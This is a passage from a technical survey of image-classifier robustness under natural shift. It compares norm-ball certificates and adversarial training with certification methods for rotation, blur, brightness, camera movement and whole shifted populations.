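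Certified accuracy may also be a poor predictor of accuracy under natural shift because it partly measures how easy a network is to analyse. The adversarially trained networks rank last by certified accuracy because they are hard to analyse, which is unrelated to fog or blur.

### Adversarially trained networks on altered images

Most other evidence concerns *empirically robust* networks, which withstand known attacks, usually thanks to adversarial training, but have no certificate.

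The studies from 2019 to 2021 found the same division between corruptions. Kireev and colleagues (2021), the source of the CIFAR-10-C pixel distances above, showed that adversarial training with small perturbations can improve accuracy on corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both improved accuracy on high-frequency corruptions, such as noise and some blurs, but reduced it on low-frequency ones, such as fog and contrast. The certified networks of Mao and colleagues later behaved much the same way.

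The best-known result on rotation is from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019). Engstrom and colleagues searched over small rotations and sideways shifts of each image and found that simple combinations of the two often fool a classifier. Networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ attacks were also vulnerable. The test counts a classifier as wrong on an image if it fails at any combination of angle and position in the range, so a classifier can do badly on it and still get most randomly tilted photographs right.

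### Newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues ran the largest test on unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings, which took about a billion predictions. Of these models, 86 had been modified for robustness through adversarial training, special changes to the training images or a different design. Another 30 had much more training data than usual.

On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the ordinary models lie almost exactly on the curve that defines effective robustness. Their standard accuracy explains practically all the variation in their ImageNetV2 accuracy ($r^2=1.00$). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual scenes, standard accuracy explains 95% of the variation.

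The researchers then tested whether models that do unusually well under artificial changes also do unusually well on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for the standard corruptions and −0.05 for attacks in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, so effective robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation and effective robustness to attacks for almost none.

These correlations would be low even if norm-ball robustness helped a little, because the models hardly differ in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with high standard accuracy, those furthest above the curve exceeded it by only one or two points, and they had been trained on far more data. The result does rule out a large benefit, which would have lifted the adversarially trained models well above the curve.

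Adversarially trained models do better on some photographs than on others. Taori and colleagues tested models on short stretches of video whose frames look alike to people, and counted a model as correct only if it classified every nearby frame correctly. This criterion resembles a norm-ball certificate, although neighbouring frames usually differ by more than a certified radius. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so on the first set an ordinary network of the same design was clearly the better choice.

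On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so its training improved accuracy in absolute terms. This may be because a network that cannot use faint pixel patterns must rely more on outlines, which survive in a painting. But this was a single model, and it also had a component that removes noise from its internal features, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

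### Larger models and training sets

The models in that study date from 2020 or earlier, and today's networks are larger and are trained on far more images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) evaluated 55 ImageNet models, including newer designs. Among models of the same design, it found a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shift. Pre-training on more data, or without labels, considerably improved robustness to natural shift.

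Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They applied corruptions, artistic renditions, overlaid shapes and other visible changes, and measured the share of correctly classified images that each model then got wrong. This failure rate fell by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images, or 13.5 points over the whole range. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points.

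The effects of data and model size are hard to separate because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger. Data quality also mattered. The largest DINOv2 model performed best, with a failure rate of 10.3%. It was trained on carefully selected, unlabeled images, while the SigLIP models had about 155 times as much training data and did slightly worse.

Zimmerli and colleagues didn't measure robustness in a norm ball, so their study can't show whether it helps under natural shift. It does show that model size is another variable a fair test has to control. They cite earlier work in which larger models were also more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. If size improves both kinds of robustness, the two will be correlated across models of different sizes, even if neither affects the other.

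In the same study, ResNet-50 networks trained on images overlaid with geometric shapes learned to tolerate other arrangements of shapes but not shapes in new colours. Their robustness transferred only to similar changes, as it does for networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial attacks.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compares several image networks used within systems that describe images or answer questions about them. Networks with large-scale adversarial training kept more of their performance than other robust networks for every corruption type and severity. But those other networks were also trained for robustness, so the advantage may come from scale rather than norm-ball robustness. The tasks also differ from classification.

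Yang and colleagues studied ordinary networks, and their method targets corruption directly. They measured how much each internal feature changes when the image is corrupted, relative to how much the image itself changes. Networks restricted to the more stable half of the features in an early layer lost less accuracy under corruption. They then built a training method that favours stable features. For a ResNet-50, it lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 72.4, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.7% to 74.5%.

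A norm-ball certificate also limits how much a network reacts to changes, but it covers every direction in pixel space equally. Yang and colleagues' method requires stability only in the directions that corruptions take, so the network can still react strongly to changes in other directions. Yang and colleagues warn that findings about adversarial robustness may not apply to fog and blur, which change the whole image, but they don't test this.

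None of these recent studies compares certified radii with accuracy under shift.

### Can norm-ball robustness do harm?

The evidence so far suggests that a larger certified radius often doesn't improve accuracy under natural shift. Some researchers also argue that requiring robustness in a norm ball makes classifiers worse at handling natural changes. This argument has at least three versions, and each depends on how large the ball is compared with the differences between classes.

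Tramèr and colleagues argue that a classifier must miss real changes of class if the certified ball is large enough to include them. At the usual radii for photographs, the ball rarely contains another class, so this argument doesn't explain why certified CIFAR-10 classifiers perform badly on foggy images.

In *Can We Have It All?* (2021), Kamath and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness to rotation and robustness to norm-bounded pixel attacks. Training networks to handle progressively larger rotations made them less robust to pixel attacks, and training for larger pixel attacks reduced their robustness to rotation. They also prove that the trade-off exists in a simple statistical model.

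To see how such a conflict can arise, suppose a classifier must tell an image $x$ from an image $x'$ of another class. It must give the right answer if either image is rotated by up to $t$ degrees and then changed by up to $R$ in ℓ2. This is possible only if no rotated version of $x$ comes within $2R$ of a rotated version of $x'$:

$$\min_{|\theta|,|\theta'|\le t}\|T_\theta x-T_{\theta'}x'\|_2 > 2R$$

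As $t$ grows, the two images can be made more alike, so the largest possible $R$ shrinks or stays the same. For example, let one class be a 32 × 32 image with a vertical edge of contrast 0.5, and the other the same edge tilted by 20 degrees. The two images are about 8.4 apart in ℓ2, so the radius can be at most 4.2. If the classifier must tolerate 5 degrees of camera tilt either way, the closest pair differs by 10 degrees and is about 5.8 apart, so the limit falls to 2.9. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, both classes contain the same image, so no classifier can label both classes correctly.

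But even 2.9 is almost six times the usual radius of 0.5. In this example, a classifier with a radius of 0.5 could tolerate more than 9 degrees of tilt before the two requirements conflicted. Most pairs of classes differ in more than the angle of an edge, which makes both requirements easier to meet together. The conflict that Kamath and colleagues observed is therefore probably due more to what networks learn from a given kind of training than to a limit on what is possible. Training on rotated images and pixel noise together might reduce it.

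Third, Moayeri and colleagues argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that merely accompany the object, such as its background. Accuracy falls when those features change.

The small X-ray whose only sign of disease is a bright patch shows why this could happen. Erasing the patch changes the image by 3.5 in ℓ2, so a classifier that relies on the patch can have a certified radius of at most half that, or 1.7. Suppose 90% of the patients with pneumonia, but only 10% of the healthy ones, were scanned on a machine that brightens the whole image by 0.1. Images from the two machines differ by 5.5, so a classifier that uses only overall brightness can have a radius of 2.8.

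| Classifier | Accuracy in training | ACR in training | Accuracy when all patients use one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the patch | 100% | 1.7 | 100% |
| Checks overall brightness | 90% | 2.5 | 50% |

The last figure assumes equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. The classifier with the larger average radius is useless once the hospital gets rid of one of the machines. Training for ACR, or for certified accuracy at any radius between 1.7 and 2.8, would favour this classifier. Training for certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would favour the patch, which is the correct feature, because it is strong enough to be certified at that radius and gives the right answer more often.

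The argument therefore depends on the assumptions that the misleading feature changes the pixels more than the real one does, and that training rewards larger radii than the real feature can support. The first assumption is plausible for X-rays, where disease can be subtle and differences between machines affect the whole image, but less plausible for photographs with a large object in the middle.

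### Do these results apply to certified classifiers?

Some evidence suggests that robustness to adversarial attacks and certified robustness are correlated. In *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) turned adversarially trained networks into smoothed classifiers without retraining them. They report that the networks that withstood attacks better also tended to get better ℓ2 certificates.

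But the two kinds of robustness aren't interchangeable. The table shows what happened when Nandy and colleagues applied ordinary smoothing to four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training of the base network | Accuracy after smoothing | ACR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 0.035 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 13.8% | 0.154 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 30.4% | 0.367 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.1% | 0.494 |

Adversarial training raised ACR, but the smoothed classifiers got most images wrong because smoothing adds much more noise than an attack does. To fix this, Nandy and colleagues adjusted the network's normalisation statistics using clean images with added noise. They also chose the noise level separately for each image. This raised the ACR of the network trained on ℓ2 attacks to 1.102. However, the usual proof for smoothing assumes one fixed noise level, so it doesn't by itself certify this radius.

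Results from adversarially trained networks carry over to certified ones most reliably for which corruptions the networks handle well or badly. Mao and colleagues tested both kinds, and on the corruptions that certified training handled badly, adversarial training usually did no better than standard training. The seven smoothed classifiers also improved on blur but not on fog.

The inference is weaker for the size of the gain or loss. Certified networks usually lose more clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, for example, Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained networks classify about 79% of clean images correctly, and their certified networks at most 54%. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted photographs well, so the certified networks would probably do worse on a newly collected test set, even with the same effective robustness.

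## Can rotation, scaling or blur itself be certified?

A typical norm-ball certificate covers less than a degree of rotation, even for a simple 32 × 32 image, and training for a larger ball doesn't reliably help under natural shift. A transformation certificate instead proves that the label stays the same at every angle within a range. A rotation varies only by its angle, so the versions of an X-ray tilted by −5 to 5 degrees form a curve through the space of images. A proof that covers only this curve can reach much further from the original than one that covers a norm ball, which extends in every direction (3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image).

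Researchers have adapted randomised smoothing and bound propagation to certify classifiers against shifts such as rotation, scaling and blur. For shifts without a usable formula, they train a network to imitate the shift and certify the classifier against the imitation.

### Smoothing over brightness and blur

Randomised smoothing usually adds noise to the pixels. To certify robustness to brightness changes, we can randomise the brightness instead. The classifier makes many copies of the image, brightens or darkens each one by a random amount and takes a majority vote over its predictions for the copies.

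The usual proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two images. It also works for brightness changes because they add up. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3, so an image and a brightened version of it have the same possible copies, with different probabilities. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proves that the radius formula for pixel noise holds for every change that adds up in this way.

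For brightness, $\sigma$ is the spread of the random brightness changes, and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is a change in brightness rather than a distance between images. Suppose $\sigma=0.2$ and the base classifier labels 95% of the copies of an X-ray "pneumonia". The radius is then 0.2 × 1.64 = 0.33, so the label holds if the image is brightened or darkened by up to 84 grey levels. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 on a 32 × 32 image covers a uniform brightness change of up to 2.3 levels.

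This lowers accuracy only slightly, because the base classifier only has to handle brighter and darker images, not heavy grain. On ImageNet, the brightness classifier in *TSS* gets 72.2% of unaltered images right, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Its certified accuracy is 70.0% for brightness changes of up to 0.4 either way. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 18.4% in a search of that range for changes that fool it.

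The arithmetic assumes that pixel values can go above 1, but a camera clips anything brighter than white to 1. A pixel at 0.9 that is brightened by 0.2 and then darkened by 0.2 therefore ends at 0.8 instead of 0.9. *TSS* certifies brightness changes without this clipping, so its certificates don't strictly cover an overexposed photograph.

Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels with weights from a bell curve, also adds up if we measure it by the squared width $\alpha$ of the curve. A blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Since a blur can't be negative, *TSS* draws $\alpha$ from an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. If the mean is $\mu$ and a share $p$ of the copies get the winning label, the certificate covers every blur with

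$$\alpha<\mu\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

The table applies this formula to a blur of width 6 ($\alpha=36$) and adds the accuracies that *TSS* reports on ImageNet.

| Mean $\mu$ | Votes needed to certify | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 53.2% | 48.4% |

With little random blur, the vote must be almost unanimous. More blur allows a smaller majority, but the classifier then sees blurrier copies and gets more images wrong.

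### Sampling angles for rotation and scaling

Two rotations in a row don't exactly equal one combined rotation, because each one interpolates the pixels. The same is true of scaling. If someone has already rotated an X-ray by 5 degrees in software, the copies that the classifier rotates again have been interpolated twice, while its copies of the upright X-ray have been interpolated once. The two sets contain slightly different images, so the vote on one set doesn't bound the vote on the other.

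*TSS* therefore goes back to pixel noise and covers the range of angles with many overlapping ℓ2 balls. The difficult part is proving that no angle has been missed, which takes two levels of sampling:

1. Choose a few hundred angles and compute a certified radius for the rotated image at each. This is the expensive step, because each radius requires thousands of noisy copies.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring angles, choose a finer set of angles and measure how far the image at each is from the nearer of the two certified images. This doesn't require running the classifier.
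3. Compute a limit on how fast these distances can change with the angle, from the differences between neighbouring pixels. It gives the most that a distance can exceed the measured values between two fine angles.
4. Accept the certificate if the largest possible distance is below the smallest certified radius and the label is the same at every sampled angle.

For CIFAR-10, one setting used 556 angles, with 200 finer ones in each gap. Measuring the distances took less than two seconds per image, and the measurements can be reused for any classifier. To reduce the number of votes needed, the program stops sampling at an angle once the radius is large enough, and rejects the image at the first angle that fails. Certification still takes up to about 200 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

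The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. To measure accuracy under attack, the researchers searched each range for the settings most likely to fool the classifier.

| Dataset and change | Certified accuracy | Same classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
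| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The 30.4% certified accuracy was the first rigorous result for rotation on full-size ImageNet images. But the certified classifier was hardly more accurate under the rotation attack than an ordinary network, and it got 46.2% of upright images right, against the ordinary network's 74.4%. Under the scaling attack, it was clearly less accurate than the ordinary network. Certifying rotation with pixel noise lowers accuracy on upright ImageNet images because the classifier must recognise very grainy images to close the gaps between sampled angles. Halving the noise raised accuracy on upright images to 55.6% but lowered certified accuracy for rotation to 9.8%.

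### Does the certificate apply to the image that arrives?

The procedure in *TSS* starts from the upright image, but a hospital that receives only a tilted X-ray wants to know whether the upright one would have had the same label. A rotation certificate computed from the tilted image may not cover the original, because interpolation prevents a 5-degree rotation back from recovering it exactly. Norm-ball certificates don't have this problem because distance is the same in both directions. If the original lies within 0.3 of the new image, a certificate of radius 0.3 around the new image covers it.

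Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish between two guarantees. An individual guarantee proves that the image the classifier receives gets the same label as its unseen original. The other guarantee, obtained by certifying a test set in advance, gives the share of new images that should be classified correctly and stably. They call it "distributional", but it assumes that new images come from the same source as the test set, whereas a distributional certificate covers shifted populations. *TSS* and most other work on rotation provide only this test-set guarantee.

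To obtain an individual guarantee, Fischer and colleagues calculate the possible range of each pixel in the unknown original. Each pixel in the rotated image is a weighted average of four original pixels, so its value limits the possible values of those four. They use these ranges to bound the interpolation error. The classifier then applies two layers of smoothing: it rotates the image at random, and it adds pixel noise to each rotated copy to absorb the error. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, the classifier was right on 82% of attacked images, and for 81% it could prove that the upright digit had the same label. This took 200 random rotations with 10,000 noisy copies each, or two million network runs per digit.

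For larger images, the pixel ranges become too loose. Another version needs less computation. It estimates the interpolation error from training images and assumes the estimate holds for nearly all new images. With it, the researchers certified that 91 of 100 digits rotated by up to 30 degrees were classified correctly and given the same label as their originals. But the assumption could fail if a new scanner produces sharper images, because these have larger interpolation errors.

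The test-set results are weaker on photographs. Certified accuracy for rotations up to 30 degrees was 90% on digits and 22% on CIFAR-10, where *TSS* later reached 63.6%. It was 16% on ImageNet, where Fischer and colleagues estimated the error from ten random rotations, so that figure holds only against random rotations and not against every angle. (These are corrected figures, because the first published version contained a programming error.)

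Voting over randomly rotated copies of an image can also help ordinary networks, though without any proof of robustness. On rotated images chosen to fool the network, voting raised accuracy from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. The attack targeted the network and not the vote, so an attack aimed at the vote might lower accuracy further. Still, a hospital that mainly wants better accuracy on tilted images may gain more from the vote than from a certificate.

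### Bounding every pixel over a range of angles

Bound propagation, whose proofs hold with certainty, needs bounds on the input. For a norm ball, these are the pixel values plus or minus a constant. For rotation, the 2019 method DeepG computes two straight lines for each pixel, one below the pixel's value at every angle and one above it.

Take a pixel near an edge whose value is 0.30 at 0 degrees, 0.36 at 1 degree and 0.50 at 2 degrees. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG finds the lower line:

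1. Fit a line as closely as possible below the sampled values, such as $0.26+0.10\,\theta$.
2. Limit how fast the pixel can change. If its value changes by at most 0.2 per degree, the gap between the pixel and the line changes by at most 0.3 per degree.
3. Measure the gap in the middle of many small intervals and lower the line until it is safe. With 100 intervals, no angle is more than 0.01 degrees from a midpoint, so the gap can be at most 0.003 smaller than at the nearest midpoint. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is −0.002, lowering the line by 0.005 makes it valid at every angle.

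The lines depend on the angle, so they limit which pixel values can occur together. Plain intervals would also allow images in which one part has rotated by 2 degrees and another has not rotated at all. Interval bounds failed for the two-neuron network for the same reason.

Pixel values follow curves as an image rotates, and straight lines approximate those curves better over small ranges of angles. Verifiers therefore split the range and certify each piece separately. On digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86% of images with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces, which matches the network's accuracy on upright digits.

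DeepG is slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues developed a faster version, Super-DeepG, by replacing its iterative searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. On CIFAR-10 with rotations up to 10 degrees, both methods certified 65% of images for a network with 74% accuracy. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG took 7.6, or 1.9 with fewer sampled angles. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers used only 100 test images, so the 65% figure has a margin of error of about nine points and is hard to distinguish from the 70.6% in *TSS*.

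*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the network for a faster but less precise verifier. The verifier bounds each step of a rotation separately, including the sine, the cosine and the interpolation, and compensates for the lost precision by dividing the range of angles into very short pieces. In tests by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, it divided the range from −10 to 10 degrees into 100,000 pieces and certified 63% of CIFAR-10 images in about one second each. On a network without this training, it never certified more than 23%, even with 443 seconds per image, whereas Super-DeepG certified 65% of the same images. As with norm balls, a low certified accuracy may reflect the verifier rather than the network.

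On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG also certified 18% of images for rotations up to 5 degrees on a network with no special training for rotation. That took 3.7 seconds per image. No deterministic result here covers full-size ImageNet photographs.

### Camera movements

Rotating an image in its own plane corresponds to only one way in which a camera can turn. Engineers call it roll. A camera can also tip up or down (pitch) or turn left or right (yaw), and both change the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend pixel bounds to these movements for flat objects such as road signs and runways. For a yaw of $\psi$, the pixel in column $u$ of the new view shows what was in column $u_0$ of the old one:

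$$u_0=x_c+f\cdot\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi}$$

Here $x_c$ is the centre column and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Unlike in a plain rotation or enlargement, the denominator varies from column to column, so one side of the picture stretches more than the other.

The table gives the share of 100 images that they certified for movements between 0 and 5 degrees, using networks from a verification competition.

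| Movement | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues point out that rotations are common in training data, which helps with roll. The size of the movement probably matters too, because a yaw moves the image more than a roll of the same angle. A yaw of $\psi$ shifts the centre of the image by $f\tan\psi$. The focal lengths in the experiment appear to be at least one and a half image widths, so a yaw of 5 degrees moves the centre of a 32-pixel image by 4 pixels or more. A roll of 5 degrees leaves the centre in place and moves the corners by 1.9 pixels.

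The 0% for traffic signs means that the verifier certified none of them, not that the network misreads every sign. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases, which also include sideways, vertical and forward movements. Failures in the other cases don't prove a misreading either, because the pixel bounds include some images that no camera would produce. Shorter ranges are easier to certify. The certified share of digits under yaw rises from 25% at 5 degrees to 76% at 1 degree, so splitting the range, as Super-DeepG does, might certify more.

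How the software fills the uncovered border can also change the result. For a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 34% of images when the border was filled with black and 42% when it was filled with copies of nearby pixels. On traffic signs, the choice of filling made no difference.

In a more practical test, Durand and colleagues used a classifier for pilots that detects whether the runway is visible. The classifier had not been trained for robustness, and they could certify 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

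### Bounding a blur kernel

Blur should be easier than rotation for bound propagation. A blur kernel is the set of weights with which each pixel mixes with its neighbours. If each of the two horizontal neighbours has weight $w$, the new value of pixel $i$ is

$$x_i(w)=(1-2w)\,x_i+w\,(x_{i-1}+x_{i+1})$$

For a given image, this is a straight line in $w$, so the upper and lower lines coincide and the only slack comes from the network.

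The earlier classifier answers "edge" if the right half of an image is brighter than the left half by more than 0.48 on average. For an image with a single edge of contrast 0.5, the blur changes only the two columns next to the edge, by $0.5w$ each. The difference between the halves becomes $0.5-0.0625w$, which stays above 0.48 as long as $w$ is below 0.32. The classifier's ℓ2 radius of 0.55 guarantees the answer only up to a weight of about 0.08, a quarter of the exact limit. Averaging all three pixels equally ($w=1/3$) brings the difference just below 0.48 and flips the answer.

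A Gaussian blur of variable width is more complicated, because its weights change nonlinearly with the width. One could bound each weight with straight lines, as DeepG does for pixel values. None of the deterministic methods that *TSS* used for comparison supported Gaussian blur.

### Learned models of a shift

Zoom blur and pixelation are harder to certify by smoothing because two of them in a row don't amount to a single one with a different strength. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate such a change. It encodes the image and the strength of the change separately, adds the two codes together and turns the sum into an altered image:

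$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big)$$

Inside the network, changing the strength $\theta$ adds a term to the code, a kind of change that smoothing can handle. The effects of repeated changes still don't add up exactly, so the method also adds random noise to the code to cover the mismatch. The certified radius is the usual radius divided by $M^*$, which is 1 with no mismatch and grows as the mismatch grows. If the largest mismatch, measured by the difference between two derivatives, is 1, then $M^*=\sqrt2$ and the radius shrinks by 29%.

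The proof applies to the network's imitation of the transformation rather than to the transformation itself. Hao and colleagues also bound the effect of the approximation error and argue that this effect is negligible in practice. Their argument requires the imitation to be accurate on the images being classified. If the network learned zoom blur from photographs of animals, its error on chest X-rays could be much larger.

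One can also certify a classifier $f$ against a shift that a generator $G$ has learned from examples. $G$ turns an image $x$ and a latent code $z$ into a shifted image, as in the work of Wong and Kolter. The certificate proves that $f(G(x,z))=f(x)$ for every code with $\|z\|\le r$. Since $G$ and $f$ are both networks, bound propagation can treat them as one longer network. Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*.

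The value of such a proof depends on the generator. If the generator ignored the code and returned the original image, every correct prediction would be certifiable at any radius, and the certificate would be worthless. A more realistic generator might have learned thin fog but not thick fog. It might also produce images unlike any real weather, and the classifier could then fail to get a certificate for reasons irrelevant to real weather.

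We could try to cover the generator's errors by also requiring a norm-ball certificate around every image it produces, so that a real foggy image would be safe if it lay within, say, 0.5 of a generated one. But an average error of 2.5 grey levels per value puts a 32 × 32 image outside that ball. Checking the generator also requires pairs of clear and foggy images of the same scene. We can simulate such pairs for fog, but a new hospital, where a learned model would be most useful, usually has none.

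### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it proves | Largest images tested | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over brightness or blur (*TSS*) | Majority label constant over the range, with 99.9% confidence | ImageNet | 100,000 network runs |
| Pixel noise at sampled angles (*TSS*) | The same, for rotation and scaling | ImageNet | 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet |
| Lines for each pixel (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues) | The network's own label constant over the range, with certainty | TinyImageNet | 0.4 seconds for digits, 2 to 8 for CIFAR-10 |
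| Pixel bounds for camera movement (Durand and colleagues) | The same, for flat scenes | Traffic signs | 50 seconds for digits, over 90 minutes for traffic signs |
| Smoothing over an imitated shift (Hao and colleagues) | Majority label constant over the imitation, and over the real change if the error is small | Varies | Training the imitation, then many network runs |
| Bounds through a generator (Wu and colleagues) | The network's label constant over everything the generator produces from a set of codes | CIFAR-10 | Bound propagation through two networks |

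For rotation of small images, Super-DeepG is now the more attractive choice because it is faster than the smoothing in *TSS* and its proofs are certain. Only the smoothing methods have results for full-size photographs. The choice also depends on the classifier, because smoothing replaces it with a majority vote, while pixel bounds can certify an existing network if it is small enough.

### Combined and unforeseen changes

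An X-ray can be both crooked and too bright, and separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't cover the combination. Suppose the score for "pneumonia" is 1 above the threshold. A tilt of 5 degrees lowers it by up to 0.75, and brightening by 0.1 lowers it by up to 0.5. The label doesn't change under either one alone, but together they could lower the score by 1.25 and flip the label.

Some combinations are easy to certify jointly. Changing brightness and contrast twice is equivalent to changing each once, and *TSS* shows that the same is true when blur and sideways shifts are included. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy for all four together was 32.8%, with a squared blur width of up to 10, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20% each.

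Adding a brightness change of up to 20% to rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet only from 30.4% to 26.8%. Under attack, the same addition lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 37.0% to 21.2%, while the certified classifier's stayed close to 37%. The certified classifier therefore had a clear advantage only when brightness also changed.

For pixel bounds, each additional type of change multiplies the number of pieces the range of changes is split into. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues used a grid of 100 pieces to certify digits for shifts of up to one pixel sideways and vertically. Three types of change, each split into 20 pieces, would require 8,000 pieces in total.

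A transformation certificate doesn't cover changes outside its formula, but the training used to obtain it may still help with them. *TSS* tested its classifier for blur, brightness, contrast and shifts on the standard corruptions at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10-C, it classified 67.4% of images correctly, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of altered images. On ImageNet-C, it classified 21.9% correctly, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix. The corruptions include several blurs, brightness and contrast, so not all of them were new to the classifier. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from that of training on altered images.

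A certificate for rotation generally doesn't cover blur either. If it comes from pixel bounds, it covers only the rotated images. If it comes from pixel noise at sampled angles, part of the ℓ2 radius may be left over. For example, if the radius is 0.5 and every rotated image lies within 0.3 of a sampled one, the remaining 0.2 covers a barely visible blur that gives each neighbour a weight of 0.03 in the one-edge image.

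Even for rotation, the certificate covers only images that software has rotated with a particular interpolation and filling rule. When a patient stands crooked, the scanner records a new image without interpolation blur and with real tissue at the borders. That image is close to a software-rotated one but not identical, so the certificate covers it only if it also includes a pixel radius at least as large as the difference between them.

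## Can accuracy and AUC be guaranteed for a whole shifted population?

A hospital that uses a classifier at a new site may care more about how many X-rays the classifier gets right in total than about any single X-ray. A distributional certificate gives a lower limit on that total, but its usefulness depends on how we measure the distance between the old population and the new one. Under one measure, a rise in pneumonia cases is a small shift and a tilt of every X-ray is the largest shift possible, while under another the reverse is true.

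### Populations with the same images in different proportions

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the *Hellinger distance*. If $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the labelled image $z$ from the old population $P$, and $q(z)$ the probability of drawing it from the new population $Q$, the distance is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_z\big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2}=\sqrt{1-\sum_z\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}}$$

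The distance is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. For example, suppose 10% of patients at the old hospital have pneumonia and 20% at the new one, and the patients are otherwise alike. The last sum is then √(0.1 × 0.2) + √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.990, so the distance is 0.10.

Let $\ell$ be a loss between 0 and $M$, with mean $\mathbb E_P[\ell]$ and variance $\mathbb V_P[\ell]$ on the old population. Weber and colleagues prove that for every population within distance $\rho$, as long as $\rho$ isn't too large,

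$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le\mathbb E_P[\ell]+2C\sqrt{\mathbb V_P[\ell]}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M-\mathbb E_P[\ell]-\frac{\mathbb V_P[\ell]}{M-\mathbb E_P[\ell]}\right]$$

with $C=\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}$. To bound accuracy, we set the loss to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At 95% accuracy the mean is 0.05 and the variance 0.0475. For $\rho=0.1$, the three terms are 0.050, 0.061 and 0.018, which add up to 0.129. The classifier therefore gets at least 87.1% right on the new population.

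The proof represents each population as an arrow with coordinates $\sqrt{p(z)}$, which has length 1 because the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. The cosine of the angle between two such arrows is $1-H^2$, so the arrows of similar populations point in similar directions. Multiplying each coordinate of the old population's arrow by the loss $\ell(z)$ gives a third arrow. If the first two arrows point in similar directions, they must make similar angles with the third. Weber and colleagues express this using the Gram matrix, the table of all dot products between the three arrows, whose determinant can't be negative. This limits the dot product of the new population's arrow with the third, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns that into a limit on the new population's loss.

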